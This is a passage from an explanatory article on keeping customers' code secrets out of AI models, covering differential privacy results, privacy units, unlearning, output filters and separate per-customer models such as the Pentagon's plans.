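Removing duplicate files takes few resources and reduces the repetition that helps models memorise. But Catal and colleagues removed both exact and near duplicates from their training files, and their models still memorised some of the code. Some providers also add repetition on purpose. When Google trained the small open model VaultGemma, it favoured its better sources, so a single document could appear up to seven times (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*).

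### Limiting what the model can learn

Differential privacy is a way of training that puts a mathematical limit on how much any one unit of data can change the model. Suppose that two training sets, D and D′, are identical except that only D contains the payments firm's file. Training involves some randomness, so even the same data can produce different models. If M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results, differential privacy requires that

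Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding the file can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. Lower values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 0.00000000011. Let S be the results in which an attacker gets the firm's password from the model. If the model had been trained without the file, the attacker would have to guess 16 random letters and digits, with practically no chance of success. Multiplying that chance by e², or about 7.4, makes almost no difference, so the attacker's chance of getting the password from VaultGemma is at most about δ, or one in nine billion. This limit applies whatever the attacker asks, even if they have the model's weights.

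The limit is much looser for facts that are easy to guess. Suppose a model trained without the file would still output, 10% of the time, that the firm's login service doesn't limit wrong guesses. Training on the file with an ε of 2 could raise that rate to as much as 74%.

To achieve this kind of privacy, a provider usually caps how much each example can adjust the model's weights, averages the adjustments over a large batch and adds random noise. The model will still learn habits that thousands of programmers share, but it should not memorize a password that appears in one file.

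Catal and colleagues tested this on six open code models with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on files from 25 popular Python projects, once without differential privacy and once at each of three ε values (10, 1 and 0.1). They then gave the models the first halves of 3,000 snippets from the training files. They counted a snippet as memorised if the model produced the second half, exactly or nearly, in any of five attempts and couldn't already do so before fine-tuning.

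Even the weakest privacy setting, an ε of 10, reduced memorisation of licence texts by about 70% and of import statements, which list the other software a program uses, by close to 100%. It reduced memorisation of control flow, the code that determines what a program does in each case, by only about 20%. This is the least reassuring result, because such code often contains a company's business rules. Stronger settings didn't reduce memorisation significantly further.

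The private models did not score significantly worse on a standard programming test or on 45 problems taken from the training files. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. With only six models, the statistical test could detect a loss only if all six got worse. The models could already write Python, so they may have kept their scores while learning little from the new files. With an ε of 1 or 0.1, they became significantly worse at predicting other code from the same collection. The privacy method didn't significantly increase training time or energy use.

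A provider that trains on customers' conversations also has to protect the prompts, because developers paste files into them. In *PrivCode++*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of canaries, including passwords and IP addresses, in the training data of four code models. With ordinary fine-tuning and 100 copies of each canary in both prompts and code, 60% to 100% of the canaries leaked, depending on the model. With an earlier private method that protected only the code, up to 40% still leaked. PrivCode++ protected both with an ε of 4, and none leaked.

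One method trains a small model privately, has it write new code, and then trains a larger model on that code. The loss in quality varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-Coder solved 56.1% of the problems in one test when only the code was protected, 41.5% when the prompts were protected too, and 22.6% when it was simply fine-tuned with differential privacy instead. Qwen2.5-Coder did slightly better with both protected than with only the code protected.

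### What privacy costs in knowledge

Google trained VaultGemma from scratch, using differential privacy throughout. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million passages in its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorisation, even when they counted near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages.

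But VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and more like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

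Part of the gap probably comes from other improvements in Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older design. But VaultGemma does especially badly on general knowledge, as one would expect from a method that stops models from learning rare facts.

Models trained with differential privacy also make false claims about things they failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims in them. On science topics, 39.5% of the claims by VaultGemma, a differentially private model, were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. Fine-tuning another model on articles about AI without differential privacy raised its accuracy from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, at an ε of 8, its accuracy was 31.6%, so it seems to have gained nothing from those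 articles.

They also taught invented facts to the original GPT-2. Without differential privacy, the model could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even at 60 appearances per pass.

Privacy training can also make a model's writing worse. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) found that models fine-tuned with stronger privacy wrote texts at least 77% shorter and at least 9% less grammatical.

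These drawbacks may matter less for customer data than for encyclopaedia articles. A provider mainly wants to learn which kinds of answers and code suggestions people find useful, and those preferences recur across thousands of conversations. It doesn't need to learn the name of one firm's server. But a provider that hopes to learn rare programming tricks from its customers would miss many of those tricks.

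### One snippet or a whole company

A privacy guarantee means little unless the provider says what counts as one unit of data. For Google's VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. If the same sequence appears twice, the copies count as separate units.

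If a provider protected the payments firm's data in this way, the password the developer pasted once would be safe, but the server name might not be, because it appears in requests all year.

In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) give a simple rule: if each unit has a guarantee of ε, then k units together have a guarantee of k × ε. A firm with 500 snippets and an ε of 2 per snippet therefore has a guarantee of 1,000. The limit is then a factor of e^1,000, which has 435 digits. Since no probability can be greater than one, this limit rules out nothing in practice.

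The allowance δ also grows. Under the simple rule, VaultGemma's δ exceeds one after only 13 sequences, by which point the guarantee offers no protection. Researchers have since proved tighter limits for the usual training method. Ganesh and Charles (2025) write in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that, under these limits, the guarantee weakens roughly in proportion to the number of examples. The guarantee could then be useful to someone who contributed five snippets, but it would still be far too weak for a firm with 500.

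A model can avoid leaking secrets even without a useful privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues found no leaks even when they planted up to 100 copies of each canary, which by the simple rule would raise their ε from 4 to 400. But the firm would then have to rely on the provider's tests, which can miss leaks.

A provider can get a proper guarantee for each user by treating everything that person contributed as one unit. It then has to limit how many examples each person contributes and add much more noise. Contributions are often very uneven. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two messages in the training data, while one had 5,049. A limit of 5,049 would require an enormous amount of noise, but a limit of two would discard nearly everything from the busiest senders.

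Ganesh and Charles found that the median was a good limit for one of the two methods they tested. Fine-tuning with either method improved a model with 350 million parameters, despite the stricter privacy. That model is tiny compared with a commercial assistant, and the noise becomes a bigger problem as models grow.

To protect the payments firm as a whole, the provider would have to set one limit for all the firm's developers together. None of these studies tried this. The limit might discard almost all of the data from a company with thousands of developers. The provider would also have to know which accounts belong to the same company. If a developer uses a personal account, the provider would probably treat them as an unrelated person, and the company's limit wouldn't cover what they paste.

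### Blocking or erasing what a model has learned

After training, a provider can compare each answer with known text and block matches. Copilot's filter for public code works roughly like this. It removed most of the matching keys in the 2023 test by Huang and colleagues, but it can't block a password that was never public.

To filter customers' passwords out of a model's answers, the provider would need a list of them, which would be awkward to keep after promising to delete the originals. It could store the list in scrambled form and still check for exact matches. This would work fairly well for a long password, but a short server name could also occur in other companies' code, so blocking it might interfere with harmless answers. The filter would do little about the comment, because a model can express the same idea in many ways. It also wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights.

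Unlearning is meant to remove the information from the weights themselves. Chu and colleagues developed a method that trains a model to become worse at predicting a secret while continuing to train it normally on the surrounding code. They tested it on 32 memorised samples at a time. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, their measures of memorisation fell by an average of 94%, and the model kept almost all of its score on a programming test. The process took about 47 seconds per sample, far less time than retraining the model would take.

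The results varied between models. CodeParrot, an older one, lost 11% of its programming score. A cruder method, which made the model unlearn whole code samples, lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score by 29%. The researchers counted a group of samples as forgotten when the model predicted them, on average, no better than code outside its training data, so a group could pass even if the model still had one password memorised. The developers also tested their own method, and *Sleeping Secrets* warns that later fine-tuning may bring some memorised material back.

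The provider also has to know what to erase. Unlearning would add little for the password, which the firm can change, but would be more useful for the server name. The comment would be harder to handle, because the provider would have to erase an idea without also erasing the fact that some login services don't limit guesses.

### A separate model for each customer

A company can avoid sharing its secrets with other customers by having a model that only its own staff can use. The provider trains a copy of its general model on the company's data, so a stranger with an ordinary account can't question the model that learned the secrets. The provider has to keep the copy, and any data collected from it, separate from the models it offers to everyone else. The company also has to pay for the extra training and for running its own version.

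The US military is considering this approach for classified information. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* described a plan, first reported by MIT Technology Review, for AI companies to train separate military versions of their models on such information. Previously, military models could read it but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would still own the data, and the companies' staff would need security clearance for access.

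These measures are mainly meant to keep outsiders away from the data. The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) reported that security experts were worried about leaks inside the organisation. Even people with clearance are allowed to see only the material they need for their work. If users cleared for different material share one model, an analyst could receive an answer based on a report they aren't allowed to read. A filing system can check a person's clearance before it opens a document, but a model's weights don't store each document separately.

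The Pentagon could train a different model for each group of users, but that would multiply the cost and leave each model with less training data. It could also keep the documents out of training. Fortune (2026) describes systems for government customers in which sensitive files stay in a secure library and the model looks up what it needs for each question. The library can check what each user may read, and the model's weights don't change. The retrieved text is still in the model's context while it answers, so this doesn't prevent the kind of leak that affected Microsoft 365 Copilot.

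The payments firm has a smaller version of the same problem. If it trained its own model on all its code and internal notes, a contractor hired for a week could ask the model about weaknesses in the login service. With a library, the firm could hide the colleague's comment from contractors and delete it once someone has rewritten the service.
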